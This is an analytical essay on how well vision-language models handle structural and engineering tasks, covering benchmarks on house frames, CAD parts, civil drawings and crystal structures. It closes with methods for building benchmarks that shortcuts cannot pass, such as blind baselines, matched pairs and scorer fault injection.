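Yang and colleagues call structural validity and visual fidelity "orthogonal", which in statistics would mean that they are uncorrelated. The generic frame is sound but looks wrong, and a house with a single joist that stops short of its support can look right but be unsound. Validity and fidelity could still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though some tall people weigh less than some short people.

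The paper's main evidence is that different models lead on the two measures. Under Planner-Atomic with the frame visible, GPT-5 built the most sound frames but had the lowest average visual score, at 0.312, against 0.376 for Gemini and 0.406 for Claude. Under Planner-Managed, however, Gemini ranked first, Claude second and GPT-5 last on both measures.

The visual averages are also hard to compare, because Yang and colleagues state that they scored only frames that had passed the structural tests. GPT-5's average covers 79.2% of its houses and Gemini's covers 45.4%. If complicated houses are harder both to build soundly and to match visually, GPT-5's average would include more of them, which would lower it.

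The pass rates for structure and looks multiply as the rates of independent events would, but this isn't evidence that the two are independent. Under Planner-Managed, 71.3% of Claude's frames passed on structure and 4.3% on looks. The product is 3.1%, exactly the joint pass rate. If the 4.3% is a share of the sound frames only, the product has to equal the joint pass rate, however closely looks and soundness are linked.

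To find out whether visual similarity and structural soundness are linked, the researchers would need to compare the visual scores of sound and unsound frames. They write that many unsound frames were nearly identical to the target, which suggests they looked at some, but they give no visual scores for these frames. The remark is also hard to reconcile with scoring only the sound frames.

DreamHouse reports T for both sound and unsound frames, and it barely differs. Claude's sound frames averaged 0.164 and its unsound ones 0.149, while Gemini's averaged 0.171 and 0.175. This is the best evidence that resemblance is a weak indicator of soundness in DreamHouse. But almost none of these frames closely resembled their targets, so the comparison doesn't show whether a good copy is more likely to be sound. In principle it should be, because every target is sound and a perfect copy would pass every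 check.

A separate experiment shows that revising a frame to look more like the target can make it structurally unsound. The researchers took sound frames with visual scores below 0.6 and let the models revise them up to ten times, with the render and the target side by side. Claude's average visual score rose from 0.408 to 0.441, and the other two models gained less. By the last attempt, between 22% and 32% of the frames, depending on the model, were no longer sound.

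The two checks therefore measure different things, and a benchmark that used only one would miss many failures. It is still unclear whether a frame's appearance helps predict its soundness, though it probably does for good copies.

### The missing human score

Yang and colleagues report no human baseline, which makes the joint pass rate in the facade condition very hard to interpret. Their pixel score compares timber frames in both conditions, so a model that sees only the cladding has to match a frame it has never seen.

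Even a perfect engineer could fail, because the image does not show how far apart the studs are. Suppose the hidden wall has studs 610 millimetres apart and the engineer designs one with studs 406 millimetres apart, which is also standard. Every third stud in the engineer's wall lines up with every second stud in the target. In each 1.22-metre stretch, a picture of both walls overlaid would show studs in four positions, only one of them shared. With the same contrast as before, the studs would score zero, although both walls are sound.

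The prompt reduces this problem by including spacings that the facade conceals, but this also makes the task less of a test of inference. Without the spacings, the model would have to rely more on its own knowledge of framing, and the pixel score would penalise more of its reasonable choices.

Studies of experts looking at real buildings don't supply the missing baseline. In *AI vs Human Expert Reasoning*, Shabrina, Asa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the construction, use and number of storeys of North Jakarta buildings from street photographs. The models agreed with civil engineers and architects about 70% of the time on average. The experts relied more on context and professional knowledge, and the models more on visible features. But the researchers treated the experts' labels as the correct answers, so the study can't show how often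 experts are wrong about what lies behind a wall.

A competent framer would presumably pass nearly all the structural tests, given the same feedback and help with the code. The framer's score for looks in the facade condition could be near zero, near perfect or anything in between, depending on how closely the generator follows the spacings in the prompt. Until someone measures that score, we can't tell whether Claude's 6.4% is far below what a person can achieve or close to the highest score the pictures allow.

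## Machine parts, drawings and crystals

If the VLMs passed the bridge test because a few visible numbers determined the answer, they should also do well on other objects that a few visible numbers describe. They should do badly when there are many numbers to get right, or when the picture hides some of them. Studies of machine parts, engineering drawings and crystals allow a rough test of this prediction. The models mostly fail where expected, but they succeed less reliably than predicted, since they also fail on many tasks where the pictures contain enough information.

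### Machine parts from pictures and descriptions

Engineers usually describe a machine part with a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which builds a solid in steps such as drawing an outline, extruding it into a block, cutting a hole and rounding an edge. A CAD program can be a parametric description, like the bridge record, but a model that writes one from scratch has to choose the steps as well as the numbers.

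*P3D-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models three tasks of this kind, with 100 cases each. In the first, the model built a single part from a written description. In the second, it built a multi-part object from one render. In the third, the assembly task, it received a render and written descriptions of the whole object and each part.

Nearly all the programs ran, except those written by one model, and the results often looked like the right kind of object, but their proportions were less accurate. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each result by comparing views of it with views of the original. It gave the objects it had built itself from one render an average of 0.65 out of 1 for being the right kind of object and 0.43 for shape and proportions. Having a model judge its own output is an obvious weakness, although its ratings ranked a small sample of objects in nearly the same order as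 people's ratings did.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on all three tasks. The researchers split its assemblies into parts and paired each part with a real one. They aligned the position and rotation of each pair before comparing them, so a part in the wrong place could still count as a match. Even so, only about 59% of GPT-6 Astra's parts matched a real part, and about 51% of the real parts had a match.

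Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that assemblies are much harder than single parts, but they warn that the tasks differ in their inputs, objects and scoring. On geometric accuracy alone, GPT-6 Astra did about as well on assemblies (68.2 out of 100) as on single parts with written dimensions (68.8). This comparison favours the assemblies, because the researchers rescaled only the assemblies before scoring. GPT-6 Astra's lowest geometric score, 58.9, was for objects built from a render alone. That task used the most complex objects, and a single render hides their far sides.

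The written descriptions of single parts gave the dimensions, counts and positions, so hidden features can't explain the errors on these parts. GPT-6 Astra's programs in one format gave the right answers to 91% of the questions about these quantities, but the solids had an average volume overlap (IoU) of 0.62 with the targets. Gaps in the descriptions may account for some of the difference, but a few wrong numbers can also lower the overlap of a shape that is mostly right.

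The more parameters an object has, the less likely a model is to get them all right. If a model gets each number right 91% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every number right in 57% of objects with six parameters but only 15% of objects with twenty. The bridge record had six geometric numbers.

### More faces, less overlap

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by sorting parts by their number of faces, meaning flat or curved surfaces. It evaluated eleven systems on a benchmark of 18,000 objects. The table shows the median volume overlap for two collections of parts that need only outlines and extrusions. The two VLMs received one render of each part, while CADFit, a specialised program, received the complete 3D surface.

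| Collection and median number of faces | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CADFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 faces | 0.642 | 0.705 | 0.986 |
| Base, 12 faces | 0.547 | 0.588 | 0.966 |
| Base, 27 faces | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.919 |
| Extrude, 10 faces | 0.570 | 0.612 | 0.973 |
| Extrude, 80 faces | 0.290 | 0.282 | 0.835 |
| Extrude, 358 faces | 0.312 | 0.251 | 0.835 |

The scores fall as the number of faces rises, which the explanation predicts, but they level off in the second collection. Some of the errors come from programs that failed to run, not from misreading the picture. These programs counted as zero overlap, and across the whole benchmark they made up about 20% of Claude's programs and 27% of Gemini's. The models also had only one attempt, without tools or feedback, so these scores understate what current AI agents can do.

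A single render hides the far side of the part, but that doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Doris and colleagues gave the VLMs four views instead of one, their overall scores changed comparatively little. The models apparently failed to use much of the information in the single view. CADFit's large lead doesn't settle how much the hidden sides matter, because CADFit, unlike the VLMs, was built for this task.

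The ranking of the systems that worked from images depended on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest volume overlap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Chamfer distance. CAD-Coder, a model trained for CAD, had the largest share of surface points close to the other surface (within 1% of the part's bounding diagonal).

Part of this disagreement comes from how the researchers scored failed programs. They counted failures as zero for volume overlap but left them out of the Chamfer distance, so frequent failures hurt a model's score only on volume overlap. But even for programs that ran, volume overlap and the surface measure had a rank correlation of just 0.57, where 1 would mean they ranked the results identically.

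Volume overlap is especially poor at detecting small features. Suppose a square plate is 100 millimetres wide and has a bolt hole 10 millimetres across. A copy without the hole has an overlap of 0.992 with the original, even though it can't be bolted in place.

### The same questions with pictures and with code

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same 2,400 questions in two ways to find out whether they struggle to see a part or to reason about it. In one version the model saw renders of the part, and in the other it read the program that builds it. Each answer is a number, such as a count of chamfered (beveled) edges. Ratios had to be within 5% of the true value, and whole numbers had to be exact.

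Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score with pictures, 58.7%, while the best score with code was about 83.8%. A blind baseline, which replaced the pictures with blank ones, scored 37.5%, so even the best model gained only about 21 percentage points from seeing the part.

The pictures hardly helped on questions about engineering parameters, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.6% with them and the blind baseline scored 41.8%. They helped much more on spatial questions, where Claude scored 66.8% and the blind baseline scored 29.6%.

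Zhang and colleagues take a large gap between a model's performance on pictures and on code as a sign that its errors come mainly from seeing, not reasoning. That is probably true in part, but code can also make the reasoning easier. A program may state a diameter that a viewer would have to measure, or list four chamfers that a viewer would have to recognise and count.

Models also missed visible details when they wrote programs from four views of a part. GPT-5.3 rebuilt the body of a hexagonal bolt but left out its thread and the chamfer on its head. In another case, a model spaced the coils of a spring evenly from end to end. The German standard for this spring requires the coils to close up at each end, which gives the spring flat surfaces to rest on. The model's spring looked roughly right but would not have stood square under a load. The end coils were visible, so the model failed to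 notice or understand them.

The researchers also asked models to edit existing programs. A model scored 1 if its edit produced the target shape exactly and 0 if it brought the shape no closer to the target. With written instructions, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.865. When the researchers replaced the instructions with a render of the target, every model's score fell to nearly zero. The researchers attribute this to the render showing the shape but giving no numbers.

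Small measuring errors also greatly reduce the score for an edit. Suppose a model has to lengthen a 100-millimetre bar to 104 millimetres. The original bar already has an overlap of 0.962 with the target. If the model misreads the new length by 4% and makes the bar 108 millimetres, the overlap is 0.963 and the score is only 0.04. Models that often misjudge length by more than 10%, like those in the DisTANCE test, would gain almost nothing from a render.

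### Three drawing files with the same print

Engineering drawings let researchers test models on information that is missing from the image. In a CAD file, every line and label belongs to a named layer, such as the outline of the structure, the reinforcement or the dimensions. An engineer can select, hide or change everything on a layer at once. A black-and-white print shows the lines but not their layers, so files with different layer assignments can produce the same print.

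In *CivilCADBench*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used construction drawings of bridges and tunnels for which they had the designers' own files. They printed 232 pages and asked AI agents to rebuild each as an editable file with nine named layers. The median page had 523 separate items. The agents could write and run code, and in most tests they could also preview their drawings.

A program compared each result with the designer's file and combined five scores:

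S = 0.25g + 0.30l + 0.10a + 0.20t + 0.15d

Here g measures whether the lines are within a millimetre of the right place, and l measures whether they are also on the right layer. The term a is the share of items on any of the nine permitted layers, while t and d measure the accuracy of the text and the dimensions.

In one example, three files produce identical prints, so no visual-similarity check on the prints could tell them apart. The designer's file scores 100, a copy with everything on one layer scores 71.8, and a copy that swaps the reinforcement with the outline scores 80.7.

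Under this formula, an agent can also score 70 just by copying the picture. A file gets that score if every line, word and dimension is correct but every item is on the wrong one of the nine layers.

### Checking the scorer with known errors

Before testing any models, Zheng and colleagues tested their scorer by fault injection, which means adding known errors to correct answers to see whether the scorer detects them. They made several damaged versions of each of the 232 correct files and scored them. Some versions were missing a tenth of their lines, labels or dimensions. In others, a tenth of the labels or dimensions had one wrong digit, or a tenth of the lines were 3 millimetres out of place.

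Every error in the content lowered the score. Putting everything on one layer reduced it to 81.0 on average, and swapping the outline and reinforcement layers reduced it to 86.7. These were the two largest drops, although neither change altered the printed drawing. Shifting a whole page by 3 millimetres, which does no harm, left the score at 98.6.

The test shows that the scorer detects these errors, but it doesn't show that the penalties match their importance. Changing a digit in a tenth of the dimensions lowers d by about 0.1, which takes 1.5 points off a page with all five scores. On a real site, a wrong bar spacing could be far more serious than a line on the wrong layer. Zheng and colleagues state that their scorer doesn't check whether the structure is strong enough or meets a design code.

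### Reading, redrawing and designing

The researchers tested seven models, and the table shows the six that could rebuild more than a few pages. "Layers" is the score for lines in the right place and on the right layer. "Design" is the share of changed values that a model got right when adapting a page to new dimensions.

| Model | Reading one page | Redrawing one page | Layers | Redrawing a set | Design |
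|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 91.2 | 59.9 | 87.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5 | 90.4 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 59.8 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.4 | 81.3 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.4 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 47.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.2 | 36.2 | 30.1 | 14.5 | 6.3 |

The reading scores come from 1,800 questions, such as how far the deck surface is above a certain anchor. Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and the model has to choose exactly the right set, so a random guess is right one time in 56. The best models were reading the drawings well. On a smaller set of 122 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% with the drawing, while the three GPT models scored about 12% without it.

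The models copied what they saw almost as well. In one detail of a bridge pier, both GPT-6 models put every line in the right place, but their layer scores were 12 and 11 out of 100. Across all the pages, about 62% of the points that GPT-6 Astra placed correctly were on the right layer.

The overall score for redrawing a page understates this weakness. If GPT-6 Astra gets full marks for using only the nine permitted layers, its average scores and the stated weights give a total of about 84, not 91.2. Part of the difference may be because the researchers left layers out of the score for pages that their list of layers doesn't cover.

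The layer results fit the prediction about hidden information, but the print does contain clues to the layers. It preserves each line's thickness and style, and a drafter can usually tell whether a line depicts a reinforcing bar or an outline. GLM-5.3-Flash assigned the right layer to about 86% of the lines it placed correctly. It placed fewer lines correctly than the GPT-6 models, and those may have been the easier ones, but its result suggests that the GPT-6 models missed clues in the print. A script that warned the models about invalid layers and wrong line styles hardly changed the GPT-6 models' scores on a small set of test pages.

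The models also answered questions using the files they had rebuilt instead of the prints. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 93.4% with its own files and 95.9% with the prints. Its files therefore preserved nearly all the information needed to answer the questions, despite the errors in their layers, which a benchmark that tested only reading would have missed.

Every model scored lower when rebuilding a set of 5 to 14 related pages than when redrawing the same pages one at a time. GPT-6 Astra lost only 3.4 points per page, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 25.9. Since the pages were the same, the loss came from handling many at once. The models made only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many tool calls for a whole set as for one page, so they did much less work on each page.

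### Copying the old page beats the best models

In each of the 19 design tasks, a model received the editable file of an existing page, pictures of the rest of the set and new dimensions. One task was to widen a concrete slab from 325 to 350 centimetres and update everything that depended on the width. The original designers had adapted the same pages in the same way, so the researchers had the correct results.

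A small change can affect many values. Suppose the 325-centimetre slab has a lengthwise bar every 25 centimetres, including one at each edge. It has 14 of these bars, and the wider slab needs 15. The crosswise bars must also be 25 centimetres longer. Both changes affect the total length and weight of the steel, so a wrong bar count makes those totals wrong too.

The GPT-6 models usually identified which values had to change but often miscalculated the new ones. GPT-6 Astra left 18% of these values unchanged, got 48% right, and got the other 34% wrong or omitted them. In one task, it gave a reinforcing bar a length of 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712 and failed to change another bar. These errors made every total wrong.

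Zheng and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that returns the old page unchanged. The baseline gets none of the changed values right, but it scores 64.1 on average because most of the page stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55.2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.1, slightly above the baseline, mainly because it changed less of the page. Because a model can score higher by attempting less of the task, the researchers also report the share of changed values it gets right.

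Copying the old page is a shortcut, like the generic house frame in DreamHouse. The researchers chose tasks in which every changed value follows from the material the model received, so these failures, unlike those on layers, came from mistakes in using information the models had.

Even a perfect score here would be weak evidence of structural reasoning, because the example task requires the model to keep the old bar diameters and spacing rules. A model can do that without checking whether the wider slab needs more steel to carry its load.

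### Recognising a part by its outline

Anyone rebuilding a part from an old drawing may first need to identify the part. In *Blueprint2CAD*, Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether image encoders and VLMs could match line drawings with shaded renders of the same parts. They produced drawings and renders of 29,925 parts from six directions.

The encoders had to find the right part among 10,000. For comparison, the researchers also built a very simple method that reduced each view to a filled silhouette on a 16-by-16 grid and added the part's proportions. This method could not detect a blind hole, a groove or a pocket unless the feature changed the outline.

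When the program knew which direction each view came from, it found the right part from silhouettes 49% of the time. The four strongest encoders were right between 59% and 65% of the time. Outlines alone were therefore enough to reach about three quarters of the best encoder's success rate. This supports the idea that a few visible measurements can often identify a part, even among thousands.

Without the viewing directions, the silhouette method fell to 20%, while the best encoder, DINOv3, reached 43%. The encoders' main advantage was recognising a part across different views.

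Valverde and colleagues then gave six VLMs one drawing and one render at a time and asked whether the two showed the same part. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 52% and 67%. Many leaned heavily towards one answer. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, rejected 98% of the non-matching pairs but accepted only 9% of the matching ones. Asking the models to reason step by step changed which answer they favoured but didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy.

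These scores can't be compared directly with the encoders' results. An encoder had all six drawings and all six renders of each part, but a VLM had only a front-view drawing and one render, usually from another direction. A front view and a top view, for example, have only the part's width in common, so a perfect score may be impossible.

Missing information doesn't explain all the errors. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 98% of the true pairs when the render showed the right side but only 46% when it showed the top, even though each of these views shares exactly one dimension with the front. The top view may look less familiar because these parts often have holes and pockets that show up best from above.

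In another test, every picture showed the part from the right, and the model had to choose which of four renders matched the drawing. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 69.0% right, GPT-5.6 Luna 63.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 37.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The pictures almost certainly contained enough information for a much higher score. From the front view alone, DINOv3 ranked the correct part in the top 62 out of 10,000 for half of the drawings. A part ranked 62nd has about a 98% chance of ranking above all three randomly chosen alternatives. The VLM test used a different side view and a smaller pool of parts, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

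### What several views of a crystal determine

Researchers have worked out exactly how much a set of views can reveal about a crystal. A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Its repeating unit, called the unit cell, is a box described by six lattice parameters: the lengths of three edges and the angles between them. Crystals belong to seven crystal systems, such as cubic and hexagonal, according to their symmetry.

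Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models*, considered views in parallel projection. Each view gives the position of every atom and the element it belongs to, but doesn't show which dot in one view matches which dot in another. For each element, the atoms must lie somewhere in the set

A = {p : the image of p in every view v coincides with a dot of that element}

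The set A contains all the real atoms. It may also contain phantoms, which are points that line up with a dot in every view but have no atom.

Suppose two atoms of the same element have the coordinates (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the numbers give the position across, up and in depth. The front view shows dots at 0 and 1 across, and the side view shows dots at 0 and 1 in depth. Phantom points at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would fit both views equally well. A third view, along the line through the two real atoms, rules them out. Both atoms appear at the same spot in this view, while the phantoms would appear to the left and right of it, where there are no dots.

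The study's theorem gives a procedure based on this idea. The procedure takes two views from different directions and draws a line through each dot along the direction of view. Each point where two lines for the same element cross is a candidate, and the procedure keeps only the candidates that land on a dot in every other view. Two lines from different views can cross at most once, and every real atom lies on one line from each view, so the procedure finds exactly the set A. If there are no phantoms, these are exactly the real atoms.

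Polat and colleagues tested this on 1,950 crystals. They found phantoms in 15.4% of two-view combinations, 1.9% of three-view combinations, and none of the combinations with four or five views. Four views were always enough when the data were ideal.

Real pictures contain less information than the theorem assumes. It requires that the camera directions and the unit cell are known and that no atom is hidden behind another, but atoms could overlap in the renders that the VLMs saw. The researchers therefore also trained ResNet-50, an ordinary image-recognition network, to name the crystal system from the same kind of render. It got 89.5% of 210 test crystals right, so the renders contained enough information for at least that score.

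### Replacing the pictures with exact geometry

Seventeen VLMs had to name the crystal system of the same 210 crystals in two tests. They saw five renders of each crystal in one test, and read its lattice parameters and the exact position of every atom in the other.

| Model | With pictures | With exact geometry | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.8% | 91.0% | 44 | 10 |
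| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 91.9% | 54 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.0% | 79.0% | 45 | 24 |

Exact geometry raised the scores of these three frontier models by 10.0 to 19.5 percentage points, and the other 14 models improved too. Much of the difficulty was therefore in extracting the geometry from the pictures. But even with exact geometry, the three models misclassified 8.1% to 21.0% of the crystals, including some they had classified correctly from the pictures.

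These results are harder to interpret because the lattice parameters alone decide the answer for 140 of the 210 crystals, or 66.7%. For instance, if all three edges are equal and all the angles are right angles, the researchers' rule gives "cubic" without reference to the atoms. Of the other 70 crystals, 60 involve a choice between hexagonal and trigonal. The test has 30 crystals from each system, so someone who used the lattice parameters and always chose hexagonal for these 60 would probably get about half of them right and score about 81% overall. That is higher than Claude Opus 5.5's score when given the exact position of every atom.

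Eleven of the 17 models, most of them older or smaller, scored below 66.7% even when given the exact geometry. Six numbers are usually enough to solve the task, and the models had them in writing. This is the clearest failure of the prediction because it can't be explained by hidden features, poor vision or too many parameters.

The frontier models' results with pictures also go against the prediction. The renders showed the edges of the unit cell from five directions, and the lattice rules depend on angles and relative lengths, not absolute size. A viewer could therefore have found most of the answers by measuring the renders, much as in the bridge pilot, but the frontier models still misclassified between a quarter and a third of the crystals.

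In a follow-up, Polat and colleagues made the lattice less useful by moving two atoms slightly in half of the cases, which often changed the crystal's symmetry but not its unit cell. They also added measurement errors to the views and used two methods to reconstruct the atoms' positions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 42% of the 112 cases right with the lattice alone, 65% with positions from a standard method, and 75% with positions from the researchers' more accurate one. It was therefore using the atoms' positions as well as the lattice.

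## How to build tests that need structural reasoning

The crystal researchers had to change their test so that the lattice alone gave fewer of the answers before they could tell that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was using the atoms' positions. Designers of engineering benchmarks can test for structural reasoning in the same way, by looking for easy ways to pass and removing them before testing any model.

### Shortcuts and construct validity

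Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Similarly, a neural network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

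Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under harder conditions. They also adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903, so that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its result well enough. For the bridge pilot, this means withholding credit without concluding that the models lacked the ability.

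Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes rival accounts of validity. On one account, a valid test correlates with other tests as a theory predicts. This is hard to apply at present because model rankings correlate as strongly between tests of supposedly different capabilities as between tests of the same one, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks. On another account, from the psychologist Samuel Messick, validity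 depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to the claim based on it. This account suits a small engineering benchmark because its designer can check each connection separately.

### Count what the task leaves open

The first step is to list every quantity in a correct answer and note where a solver could get each one. The list is short for the bridge pilot.

| Quantity | Where a solver could get it |
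|---|---|
| Height, deck width, chord width and rise, relative to span | Measure the picture |
| Number of panels | Count them in the picture |
| Span in metres | The prompt, a typical value or a guess |
| Which members meet | The generator supplies this |
| Loads and member strengths | None of the three known tests needs them |

No entry on the list involves calculating a force. The designer also has to include the ranges the tests permit, since a typical value can fall within a wide range even if nothing was measured. Making the list requires no model runs, and it could have exposed the pilot's weakness before anyone wrote 26 tests.

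The list also records how a solver gets from the inputs to the answer. Without that, it would rule out good tests along with bad ones, because the inputs fix the answer to every well-posed question. In the example truss, the 1,856 kN force in the first diagonal follows from the picture and the load as strictly as the panel count does, but finding it requires balancing the forces.

### Run cheap solvers before release

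A designer can next try to pass the test with solvers that lack structural reasoning. One gives a fixed answer, which is enough to pass the pilot's three known ratio tests. Another returns the reference file unchanged, and it outscored both GPT-6 models on the design tasks in CivilCADBench. A third is a VLM that never receives the picture.

Blind solvers do surprisingly well on many published benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

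A blind test should remove the image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess, and Asadi and colleagues conclude that such prompts can understate the problem.

A test can keep the blind score low. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. The blind model passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times, so most of its passes were luck.

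Testing models on each question several times without the image can also keep good questions from being deleted. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. Some of the deleted questions were probably sound, because if three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions.

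A blind test shows what a model can already answer without visual input, but a model might also learn regularities in the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) check for this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every part.

This training raised the blind score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space in videos. More than half of its counting questions had the answer "2". The training made almost no difference on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably by relying on general knowledge. A bridge benchmark would be more like VSI-Bench, because a generator also tends to repeat patterns.

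Running the check on VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor. Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions with hand-written filters. For a model trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points.

None of these blind checks would have caught the pilot's visual shortcut, because measuring a bridge requires the picture. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that tests that withhold the image can't detect flaws that involve it. A designer therefore also needs a script that measures the render and fills in the form. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, adds the opposite check, in which the model sees the image but not the question. For a bridge, that would mean withholding the loads. If the score stays the same,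 the test doesn't require the model to use the loads.

As with the pilot, the script's success wouldn't prove that the models only measured, but a pass would be no evidence of structural reasoning.

### Add matched pairs

A matched pair is two items that look the same, or nearly so, but differ in one structural fact. Simple solvers reveal shortcuts that the test designer has thought of, while matched pairs can also defeat shortcuts nobody has thought of, as long as those shortcuts rely on something the two items share.

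*PhysicalRealismBench*, from the AI company Reka, applies this idea to videos. Reka simulated 250 scenes and rendered each twice, once with correct physics and once with a single violation, such as an object that vanishes or passes through another. Both versions have the same setting, lighting and objects, so a model can't find the violation by recognising a suspicious kind of scene.

The model labels each physical law as violated or not violated in the video. To get credit for finding a violation, it must also identify the object and the range of frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 39.5% under this rule. F1 combines the share of real violations that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Reporting a violation of every law in every video would give an F1 of about 18% for detection alone, and far less if the object and frames also had to be identified.

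Reka also included 50 videos in which an object passes behind another and reappears normally. Without them, a model could do well by treating every disappearance as a violation. Structural tests need similar decoys, such as a thin member that carries little force.

Pairs also make scoring stricter. If the two items have different correct answers, a solver that gives the same answer to both never gets the whole pair right, and one that picks between two answers at random does so a quarter of the time. However, pairing halves the number of different scenes a designer can test with the same number of model runs. The scenes also need careful rendering, because in Reka's early experiments models described objects resting on a plain grey floor as floating.

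Two real bridges differ in hundreds of ways, which is a reason to use realistic tasks as well as tidy pairs. But when a model fails on a realistic task, it is much harder to tell which difference mattered.

### Ask about changes

Structural reasoning includes predicting what a change would do, and a picture of the unchanged structure doesn't show that. Suppose the 60-metre Pratt truss carries 20 kN per metre of its own weight, and a heavy lorry adds 400 kN at mid-span. The diagonal just left of the middle is in tension at 389 kN. If the lorry moves one panel to the left, the same diagonal goes into compression at 106 kN. A model can't get this answer by measuring the picture. A program that can solve the truss can generate thousands of such questions.

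Questions about changes can still be easy to guess, as Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Parrots*. Their benchmark, GRIP, has five questions for each generated picture. In order, these cover observing the scene, relations, measurement, combining several steps, and predicting the result of a change. All sixteen models scored higher on predicting changes than on combining steps, so prediction seems to have been easier.

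Most of the improvement came from the distribution of answers. For the ten commercially hosted models, always giving the most common answer would score 27.5% on combining steps and 41.4% on predicting changes. Jawaid and colleagues correct for this with

adjusted score = (a − b)/(1 − b)

where a is the model's accuracy and b the score from the constant answer. After the correction, only three of the ten models did better on changes, and four were below the constant answer. A bridge test would have the same problem if removing a member nearly always made the bridge collapse, so the designer has to balance the answers.

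Models may also have memorised textbook questions about changes to a structure. Using new numbers reduces this risk. Apostolakis and colleagues store a permitted range for each number in their truss problems, so they could generate new versions, but they tested models only on the default values.

### Test the scorer

A scorer can be wrong as easily as a model. CivilCADBench checked its own scorer with fault injection, which also reveals redundant tests. In DreamHouse, fault injection would have exposed the duplicate load-path and stability tests. An over-long joist could fail both the span and deflection tests, and Yang and colleagues report that the four most common failure patterns under Planner-Atomic all included both.

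The reference answers also need checking. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark of structural engineering workflows, solves each of its reference models for the analysis program OpenSees at least twice. The second run lists the members and loads in a different order and uses a different solution method. The benchmark accepts the results only if the two runs agree to within one part in ten billion and the forces and moments balance.

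All of this takes computing time but no model runs. But designers can inject only the errors they think of. They can find more by reading actual model answers, including a sample of those that passed. They should also inject harmless changes, because rejecting sound answers makes a scorer as misleading as accepting faulty ones does.

### Report perception and reasoning separately

A model that misjudges a truss in a picture may have misread the picture or reasoned badly about what it read. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. The simplest way to do this is to run each item again with the exact geometry given as text, as the crystal researchers did with the atoms' positions. Reka also found that giving models the objects' coordinates as text substantially improved their detection of several kinds of violation.

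Zheng and colleagues split some of their questions about sets of drawings into smaller questions. Some of the smaller questions name an object and ask for a value printed beside it. Others identify the object only by a property printed on another sheet. A model that answers all the smaller questions but misses the main one has read the drawings correctly but failed to combine the facts.

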